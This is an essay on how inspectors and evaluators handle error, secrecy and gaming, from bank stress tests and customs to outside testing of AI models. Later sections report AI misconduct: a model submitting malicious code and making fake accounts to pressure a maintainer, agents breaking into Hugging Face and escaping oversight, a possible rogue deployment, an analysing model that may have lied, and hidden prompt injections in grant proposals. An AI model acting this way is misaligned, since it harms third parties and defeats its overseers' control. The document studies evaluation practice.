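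Grader errors matter most for models that rarely misbehave, for the same reason that most flags in the opening example fall on honest traders. Suppose a grader catches 95 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 8 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag 8 per cent of replies from a model that never gives a harmful one, and 8.9 per cent from a model that gives a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time. About nine in ten of the second model's flags will be wrong. The test barely distinguishes the two models, and it becomes less useful as developers make their models safer.

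### The same model on another day

Chance also causes errors, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an evaluator sets 50 tasks and calls a model dangerous if it solves at least 30. A model that solves half of such tasks in the long run will reach 30 about 10 per cent of the time, and one that solves 70 per cent will fall short about 5 per cent of the time. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 120, both error rates drop below 0.5 per cent.

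The number of attempts can change the result even more. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task, it scores 10 per cent with one attempt per task and 65 per cent if the evaluator gives it ten attempts and counts any success. The higher figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and tell when an attempt has worked. But a developer who agreed to a threshold assuming one attempt per task could fairly object if the evaluator used ten.

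Repeated testing also raises developers' risk of a false positive. A harmless model that takes twenty independent danger tests, each with a 5 per cent false positive rate, has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

### A delayed model or a hacked hospital

An evaluator that wrongly finds a model dangerous can cause the developer to delay or restrict its release and add safeguards, and can damage the developer's reputation. Customers have to wait as well. If the evaluator misses a real danger, the developer may pay damages and lose business, but much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals hack with the model's help.

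Suppose a delay would cost a developer $300 million, and releasing a dangerous model would do $30 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay a tenth. If we ignore customers' losses from the delay, it is worthwhile for society when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent, but for the developer only when that chance is above 10 per cent. A flag that is correct 15 per cent of the time would therefore justify a delay for both, while one that is correct 5 per cent of the time would justify it only for society. A bank raises too many alerts because its customers bear much of the harm from false ones, whereas a developer that judges its own model has an incentive to raise too few, because other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger.

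The disagreement shrinks if a flag leads to further testing before anyone delays a release. If two weeks of expert testing cost $20 million and reliably showed whether the danger was real, the developer would gain from paying for it whenever the chance of danger was above 0.7 per cent. But experts who reused the original test's faulty questions or biased grader would probably repeat its mistake.

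## Must the inspected party see the algorithm in order to contest it?

A party that faces a false flag has to find the error before anyone can correct it. The inspector may have used the wrong data, such as another importer's record, or run a different version of the software from the one it announced. The rule itself may also be bad, because it treats something harmless as a warning sign. If the inspector discloses the data it used, the party can spot wrong data without seeing the algorithm, but it can't find a bad rule that way. A bank told only that its mortgages would lose $3 billion in a recession can't tell whether one of the model's coefficients is too high, and neither can anyone else outside the regulator. Kupiec objects in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that keeping stress-test models confidential prevents independent checks of their accuracy.

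The argument against disclosure is that a dishonest party can adapt its conduct to the test. Adapting does limited harm when the test measures the violation itself. Smugglers who know that customs flags an excess above 200 kilograms may hide 190, but they can't hide 2,000. Adapting does more harm when the test relies on clues to the violation. A smuggler who learns that a certain route adds 20 points to the score can send the same goods another way, and customs loses the clue without any fall in smuggling.

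### When a published model invites gaming

Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) works out when he would be right. In its theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a model that estimates this with some error. The bank always profits from a risky asset that passes the test, but society benefits only if the asset would hold up well enough in a crisis. If the asset fails the test, the regulator makes the bank give it up, and the bank loses money or reputation.

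Suppose a bank could make three loans and would earn $10 million on each one that passes. It knows how good each loan is and how often the regulator's model makes mistakes.

| | Bad loan | Fair loan | Good loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the test | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Value to society if the bank keeps it | −$20 million | $10 million | $20 million |

If the regulator publishes the model, the bank can see in advance which loans will pass. The bank then makes all of these loans, including the bad one whenever the model mistakes it for a sound one. The expected benefit to society is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 + 0.9 × 20, or $20 million. Leitner and Williams call it gaming when the bank relies on the regulator's error in this way and ignores what it knows itself.

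If the model is secret, the bank has to compare the chance of passing, p, with the cost of failing, c. It makes a loan only if

p × 10 ≥ (1 − p) × c

If failing costs $10 million, the bank needs at least a 50 per cent chance of passing, so it drops the bad loan and society gains $24 million. If failing costs $30 million, it needs a 75 per cent chance, so it makes only the good loan and turns down a fair one for fear that the test would misjudge it. Society then gains $18 million, less than under the published model.

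The regulator can correct this excess caution by making the test easier. With a lower threshold, the three loans might pass 40, 80 and 95 per cent of the time. The cautious bank would then also make the fair loan, and society would gain $27 million, compared with $19 million if the regulator published the easier test. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure when the regulator can set the threshold freely.

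That condition often does not hold, because a regulator may have to apply one threshold to every bank, and some banks fear failing much more than others. In the extreme case, one bank does not mind failing and another would never risk it. If the model is secret, the first bank makes all three loans and the second makes none. Publishing the model would not change which loans the first bank ends up with, but it would let the second make every loan that passes. Publication is then better, as long as the loans that pass do more good than harm overall.

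A regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, for example by promising to announce when its model rates an asset especially highly and to stay silent otherwise, so that banks can treat silence as a warning. A bank that loses only $2 million by failing will make any loan with at least a one-in-six chance of passing, which would normally include the bad loan. But suppose the regulator makes an announcement in half of the cases where the bad loan would pass. Without an announcement, the loan's chance of passing is then only 10 in 90, or 11 per cent, and the bank drops it. If the bank still makes the other two loans, society's gain rises from $20 million to $22 million. The drawback is that the bank will still make the bad loan after a mistaken announcement.

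Partial disclosure is most useful for banks with little to lose from failing, because otherwise the regulator could deter them only with a test so hard that it also failed many good loans. In the final version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) mention that it may help when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. It also requires a regulator that keeps its promises to disclose, because once the regulator has seen a high rating, it would rather stay silent to make the bank more careful. Even a little disclosure can have side effects. When the Federal Reserve began to illustrate its models on hypothetical loan portfolios, it gave banks a reason to crowd into similar portfolios, because they could predict the results.

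The theory leaves out appeals, which would change its results. If appeals reversed half of the fair loans' failures, a fair loan's chance of passing would rise from 60 to 80 per cent, and the bank that loses $30 million by failing would then make the loan. A good appeals process can therefore undo some of the damage from secrecy, but the bank needs to be able to prove a model wrong without having seen it.

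### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

Openness looks safer when the inspector's main secret is where and when it will look. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler proposed what game theorists call inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces the probability of an inspection and commits to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof that this helps the inspector. The numbers in the table below are invented but meet the proof's conditions. Each cell shows customs' payoff first and then the trader's.

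| | Trader complies | Trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Customs inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −4 |
| Customs does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

Without an announcement, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the trader always complied, customs would save money by not inspecting, and then the trader would start to cheat. In equilibrium, customs inspects 20 per cent of the time and the trader cheats 20 per cent of the time. Customs loses 2 on average, and the trader gets 0.

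Now suppose customs announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of containers, chosen at random, and cannot go back on this. A trader can expect 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4, or −0.05, from cheating, so it complies. Customs now loses 0.21 instead of 2, although it inspects hardly more often than before. It gains because it can no longer stop inspecting once traders behave. For this to work, the trader has to know the odds but not which containers will be opened, since it could safely cheat with any of the others.

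Nuclear safeguards similarly use agreed tests and choose the items to measure at random. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, report that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle, and they extend it to tests that can raise false alarms. The inspector announces in advance which readings will trigger an alarm. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. With the payoffs in the table, a test without false alarms deters cheating if it catches at least 20 per cent of cheats. If each false alarm reduces an honest trader's payoff by 2, the test must catch 22 per cent when the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, and 30 per cent when it is 25 per cent. The inspector should therefore choose the lowest false alarm rate that still deters cheating.

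Leadership fails if the inspector misjudges what the other side stands to gain. If a trader would gain 6 from undetected cheating, rather than the 1 the inspector assumed, it needs a 60 per cent chance of inspection to stay honest, and it would do better by cheating at an announced rate of 21 per cent. The trader must also believe the announcement. Maschler's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify, but a real customs office might quietly inspect less than it announced when money is short.

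A fixed number of visits causes another problem, because in von Stengel's game the inspected party complies while the inspector has visits left and cheats once they are used up. Suppose customs can visit a warehouse only once in two weeks and the trader notices the visit. With the trader's payoffs in the table, customs does best to visit in the first week with a probability of one in six, and otherwise in the second. The trader complies in the first week, but if the visit took place that week, as it does one time in six, the trader cheats in the second week without risk.

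Von Stengel also assumes that an inspection always catches a violation, so a trader would learn nothing useful from a description of how officers search a container. Leitner and Williams instead assume a test with errors that the bank can recognise and exploit. This difference explains why von Stengel's theory favours openness and theirs often favours secrecy. An inspector can usually publish how often it checks and how large a discrepancy it tolerates. Publishing the clues it uses to pick suspects is riskier, because suspects can change the clues without changing what they do.

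### Challenging a result without the full algorithm

Even an inspector with good reasons for secrecy can let a party check some results, most easily measurements. The party can ask for a second test, which WTO rules allow customs to grant after an adverse laboratory result, and it needs only a sample, not the laboratory's method. A referee laboratory guards against systematic errors in the first one, but the two sides should choose it before there is a result to dispute. Otherwise, each will look for a laboratory that is likely to agree with it. Neither remedy works against a risk score, because a laboratory can't measure suspicion.

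When the algorithm produces a score, the inspector can rerun it on data that the party supplies. A trader could correct a wrong entry, or change one figure at a time to find what caused the flag. But each answer also reveals something about the algorithm. If a score adds up points for five yes-or-no criteria, a party can work out all the points from six exact scores, one for a starting case and one after changing each criterion in turn. The inspector can limit the number of reruns and answer only "flag" or "no flag". That slows down a cheat, but it also makes it harder for an honest party to locate the mistake.

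A bad rule is the hardest error to find from outside, so somebody has to examine the rule. An independent expert could study the model in confidence, test it on past cases and publish its error rates. The inspected party would have to trust the expert's competence and independence, and the inspector would have to trust the expert to keep the model secret. Validation is also weak evidence about a single case, especially if violations are so rare that most flags are false.

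A cryptographic commitment addresses the suspicion that the inspector used a different model from the one it announced. Before any inspection, the inspector runs the model file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters called a hash. It publishes the hash and keeps the model private. Changing even one number in the model would produce a different hash, so an auditor who later sees the model can tell whether it is the original.

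The auditor also needs proof that this model produced the disputed result. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to provide it for public agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency has much the same worry as the Federal Reserve, since applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the model instead of doing better science. The procedure has four main steps:

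1. The agency records a hash of the proposal as it arrived.
2. It strips out hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model such as a demand for the maximum score, and logs anything suspicious.
3. The model scores the cleaned proposal inside a secure enclave.
4. The enclave signs a record that links the proposal, the cleaned version, the model, the scoring rules and the result.

An appeal board can then check that the agency used the approved model and did not alter the proposal or the score. Bicakci stresses that these checks do not prove the score was fair or scientifically correct. Zero-knowledge proofs, an alternative that relies only on mathematics, would not require trusting the chip's maker, but they take far too much computing power for models of this size.

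The same technique could make Maschler's roulette wheel trustworthy. Customs picks a long secret number and publishes its hash. The trader then announces another number, and an agreed formula combines the two to decide which containers customs will open. The trader can't predict the list without knowing the secret number, and customs can't rig it because it committed to that number before hearing the trader's. At the end of the month, customs reveals its number and the trader checks the list.

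### Two rulings on secret scores

European courts have ruled on secret scoring in two cases about individuals. The first concerned SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked government files on the residents of selected areas and gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones. One suspicious pattern was registering several vehicles within a short time while having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood. If a person's total passed a cut-off, government analysts could file a risk report on them. The report could stay on file for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

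A group of civil-rights organisations sued the Dutch State over SyRI. The State refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the judges, because people could adapt their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion into private life. But the secrecy weakened the State's defence, because the court could not verify its claims that SyRI was a simple decision tree and that inspectors had validated the models. The judges found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. They also could not rule out bias against poor people or immigrants, which was a concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

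The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal. The judges considered the secrecy together with the large amount of data and the lack of notice, so a court might accept a secret model in a system that collected less data, informed people and let an independent body check it.

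The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month. A credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. She asked how, and the agency gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula and the values the agency had assigned to her. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her rating.

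In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman assessed by a credit agency had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, because she could not contest a decision she did not understand. A complex formula would not be enough, since most people couldn't make sense of it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which resembles rerunning the algorithm on the party's own data.

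The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This can keep the formula from competitors without letting the company decide what to withhold.

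### Firms and states

Both rulings depend on rights that protect individuals, respect for private life and access to one's personal data. A company or a government needs another legal basis. European importers have won the right to see the data behind a customs valuation, and American banks based their suit against the Federal Reserve on the rules for making regulations.

The courts' reasoning applies more widely than the rights do, since a bank is no more able than a phone customer to rebut a result it doesn't understand. Large firms such as banks have a stronger case than individuals for seeing the details, because they employ people who can read equations, and a plain summary would not help them find a faulty coefficient. But large firms also have more opportunity to use the details to game the algorithm. A bank can rearrange its loans to suit a stress test, whereas few people would move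 house or change their family arrangements to suit a fraud model.

Letting a judge see the secret could work for firms, because the inspector and the firm are usually subject to the same courts. It is much harder between states. A government that has passed intelligence to the IAEA may not want any outsider to see it, and an accused state may not trust a judge who has read evidence the state cannot answer. States therefore have a particular reason to prefer methods they can check for themselves, such as a published formula, a retained sample or access to the raw data.

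## Which outside evaluations have AI developers accepted, and on what terms?

AI developers can usually still refuse an inspection, much as the industrial states could in 1971. A private agreement sets what an evaluator may see, how long it has and what it may publish. Few of these agreements are public, but the agencies and nonprofits that signed them have described many of the terms.

### What the American government gets

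Five developers have testing agreements with the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The developers give the centre models before release, often with weakened safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do even if it would normally refuse. The agreements described by NIST also cover research and testing after release, and they allow tests in classified settings. This lets developers benefit from government specialists' knowledge of weapons, which they can't easily get elsewhere and which their own testers presumably lack.

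People outside the centre also see the results. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a task force on AI and national security. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and to help the government understand international competition in AI. It mentions no power to delay or stop a release, so the agreements apparently leave that decision to the developer.

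Industry has also had some influence over how long the government may test a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, while the signed order allows 30. A consultant quoted there says that Trump put off signing the 90-day version after objections from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of that time and a 30-day wait a sixth. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the final order an important step.

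The public hasn't seen the framework that followed. The White House went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, according to a blog post by Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. He writes that companies can submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for deciding which models count is classified. The comparable threshold in nuclear safeguards, the significant quantity, is public. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI framework, The Information reported that month. The four companies presumably know what they agreed to, but a smaller developer may not know whether its model crosses the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that skipped the test should have taken it.

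### Doubts about the testing centre

The centre that runs these tests gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

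The US government's AI testing centre is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move there and answer to two presidential advisers. The commerce secretary had already invited those advisers to help manage the centre. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

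A politically managed centre might be lenient with a developer the president likes and harsh with one he dislikes, and without published results nobody could compare how it treated them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer that wanted only a weak inspector would have little reason to do that, although more funding would probably also speed up the centre's tests.

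The government can also stop a model without using the testing agreements. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

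Export law gives a company little room to contest such a decision. It can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute the banks' trade groups used to sue the Federal Reserve. A company could still argue that the government violated the constitution, but that is much harder than showing that it skipped a required step. A developer has to consider these limits before joining a voluntary test, because the department that runs the test can also take the developer's product off the market.

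### A British test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to block a release. In 2024 it published its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use the software too, so a company that doubts a score can run a similar test itself and read the model's attempts that led to the score. The institute can still keep particular questions secret.

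In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although Anthropic could have blamed the set-up, which had internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. UK AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model attacked just as often. That makes it hard to argue that the model attacked only because it thought the person was fictional.

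Neither side dismissed the episode as a false alarm, and both could study the behaviour themselves. This test and the export-control order both involved Anthropic and came within a few weeks of each other. The order took away two of Anthropic's products, while the institute's finding caused it some embarrassment.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. To protect the companies' secrets, its staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes (METR, 2026).

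In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model writes out before it acts. The companies also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

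This result was unflattering to the companies, but the terms gave them considerable protection. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which confidential facts about itself METR could publish, and it could have the others removed or anonymized. It could also withdraw from the exercise without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for publication.

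METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. Some earlier agreements had required such approval, so the companies gave up some control on this point.

The right to leave silently can distort what readers learn. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and three have serious problems. If two of those three drop out, readers see one bad result among eight companies instead of three among ten. The 2026 report names four participants, and readers can't know whether a fifth started and left.

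METR partly remedies redactions by stating at the top of each report whether a company removed anything important to the conclusions. A company can still withhold an important fact, but METR can tell readers that something is missing. The statement for the 2026 report says that nothing important is missing except where the text notes it. Such statements depend on METR's judgment of what is important, and METR acknowledges that the report omits some interesting supporting details without noting it.

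METR also acknowledges how much it needs the companies' goodwill. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The Federal Reserve, which doesn't need banks' permission to stress-test them, publishes each bank's results.

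A developer can nevertheless keep working with an evaluator that criticises it in public. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports and has let METR review some of them. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version. In a later and much harsher review, METR (2026) found that a section on the automation of AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way its questions were framed.

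That review appeared in May. METR also lists an independent assessment at Anthropic in October 2026, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR return to much the same subject five months after the critical review. It had less to lose than a bank that fails a stress test, because METR had criticised an argument and could not make Anthropic delay a model. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution, and a company that cares less about such a reputation might have reacted differently.

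### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms.

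| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on the premises | Two days at first, six in the end |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Main model involved | No access |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free model use |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

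The seven questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the hacking test contributed. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the scope also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May onwards and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

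OpenAI explained some of the limits. It wanted to protect intellectual property, so it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. After the attack, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it meant that the investigators couldn't rerun the scenario with one detail changed, as the British institute did with Claude.

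The visit was too short for the three investigators to read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. At one transcript an hour each for ten hours a day, they would have finished 180 in six days, and most transcripts were far too long to read in an hour. They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The IAEA has a similar problem when it shares an instrument with a plant operator, although an instrument such as a scale makes no judgements about the material it weighs.

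OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, gave them a much larger set of transcripts and let them run the analysis ten times as fast as at first. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent". They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents and that this influenced their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

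Critics thought the team was far too small and the questions too narrow for an incident of this size. Some did not consider an investigation independent if the company could redact the report and refuse access next time. One proposal was to legally require companies to admit investigators after a serious incident.

The critics' strongest objection is to the report's scope, because most of the excluded questions were about OpenAI's own conduct. The report provides good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week but little evidence of how well the company had contained them. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion, so the public could check parts of OpenAI's account without the outside team. But OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, and the team gave the public an outside reading of them.

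### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The Hugging Face attack added to the pressure for outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with the White House. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a board committee is to review reports on the controls.

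On 3 December the White House and the companies set a timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. The minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Because the auditors will start work before the standards are due, they may have little to measure the companies against in their first reports.

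The government announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling developers to press ahead and police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only a start.

The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm to check controls that the firm had helped design, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. One company could keep its promise with a month of testing by specialists and another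 with a review of its paperwork.

Under the INF treaty, the inspected side could choose one of three detectors that the inspectors had brought, whereas under the accord it chooses the inspector, as far as anyone has announced. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law determines who may do that work and what they must check.

### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators complain most about time and access. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several teams often have to share one connection with a usage limit, which they reach long before they finish.

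These limits can change a result even when both sides agree on the test. Suppose an evaluator wants to give a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, or 2,000 attempts, and the connection allows 300 a day. The test will take a week. If the developer releases the model after three days, the evaluator will have managed about four attempts per task. The model in the earlier example solved 65 per cent of its tasks with ten attempts at each, but would solve only 34 per cent with four, so the shorter test would make it look about half as capable.

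Money also limits outside evaluations. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that it had received a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them, so a hundred would cost between half and all of the American testing centre's annual budget. The free model use in the OpenAI investigation lasted six days and was worth about 4 per cent of that budget, so an evaluator that had to pay for everything could afford few such investigations.

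Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says the visits are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. He told Axios that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". METR's own account of its pilot supports his explanation.

Developers' actions show their reasons for limiting outside evaluation more clearly than their statements do. Each week of testing before a release is another week in which a competitor may release first, and evaluators use computing power that could otherwise serve customers. A model without safeguards would also be dangerous if malicious users got access to it. Even among paying customers, Anthropic at first limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, and in June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune. A company that screens its customers this carefully has the same reason to screen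 its evaluators. But security does not explain why OpenAI excluded questions about its safeguards, because the investigators were already reading unredacted transcripts on its premises.

Some evaluators want to start testing much earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone decides whether to release it. The attack on Hugging Face happened at that stage, so testing the finished model for longer would not have prevented it. Testing during training, however, would require developers to let outsiders see a model while they are still working out how to build it.

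## Can a developer and an evaluator test a model without giving up their secrets?

When an outsider tests an AI model, the developer wants to protect the model's weights and the code that runs them, since anyone who copied these would have the product. The evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. If it sends them through the developer's ordinary connection, they arrive on the developer's computers as plain text, and a later model may learn the answers in training.

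Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a test's questions by itself and has memorised leaked answers to a random quarter of the test. Its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 55 per cent. On a test of hacking skill, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which hurts the developer. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a leak can make the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse the leaked requests but not similar ones.

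Test questions can leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has no good way to check. The evaluator could avoid this problem by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights for this purpose.

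### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that the problems would stay private and only Epoch would use them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. A new version of the FrontierMath paper then thanked OpenAI for its support.

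In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions except those in an unfinished "holdout" set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch did not disclose who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them.

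Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the forum post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Some readers wanted the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, because nobody could check whether OpenAI kept it. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions can each solve 25 per cent of such problems in the long run. On a test of 250 problems, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 29 per cent on average.

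Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said they could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on problems the model had not seen. A holdout set of 50 problems makes this possible but can reveal only a large effect. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the other 250 problems and on the holdout set could be due to chance.

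Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information. It changed its disclosure practices more than it changed OpenAI's access. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the benchmark has 338 problems after a June 2026 update and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

Epoch has since found a way to remove the secret from one kind of test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems whose solutions a computer can check but which mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key to leak. Few safety tests can work like this, because a computer cannot easily check whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, and nobody should try them out.

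### Three levels of access

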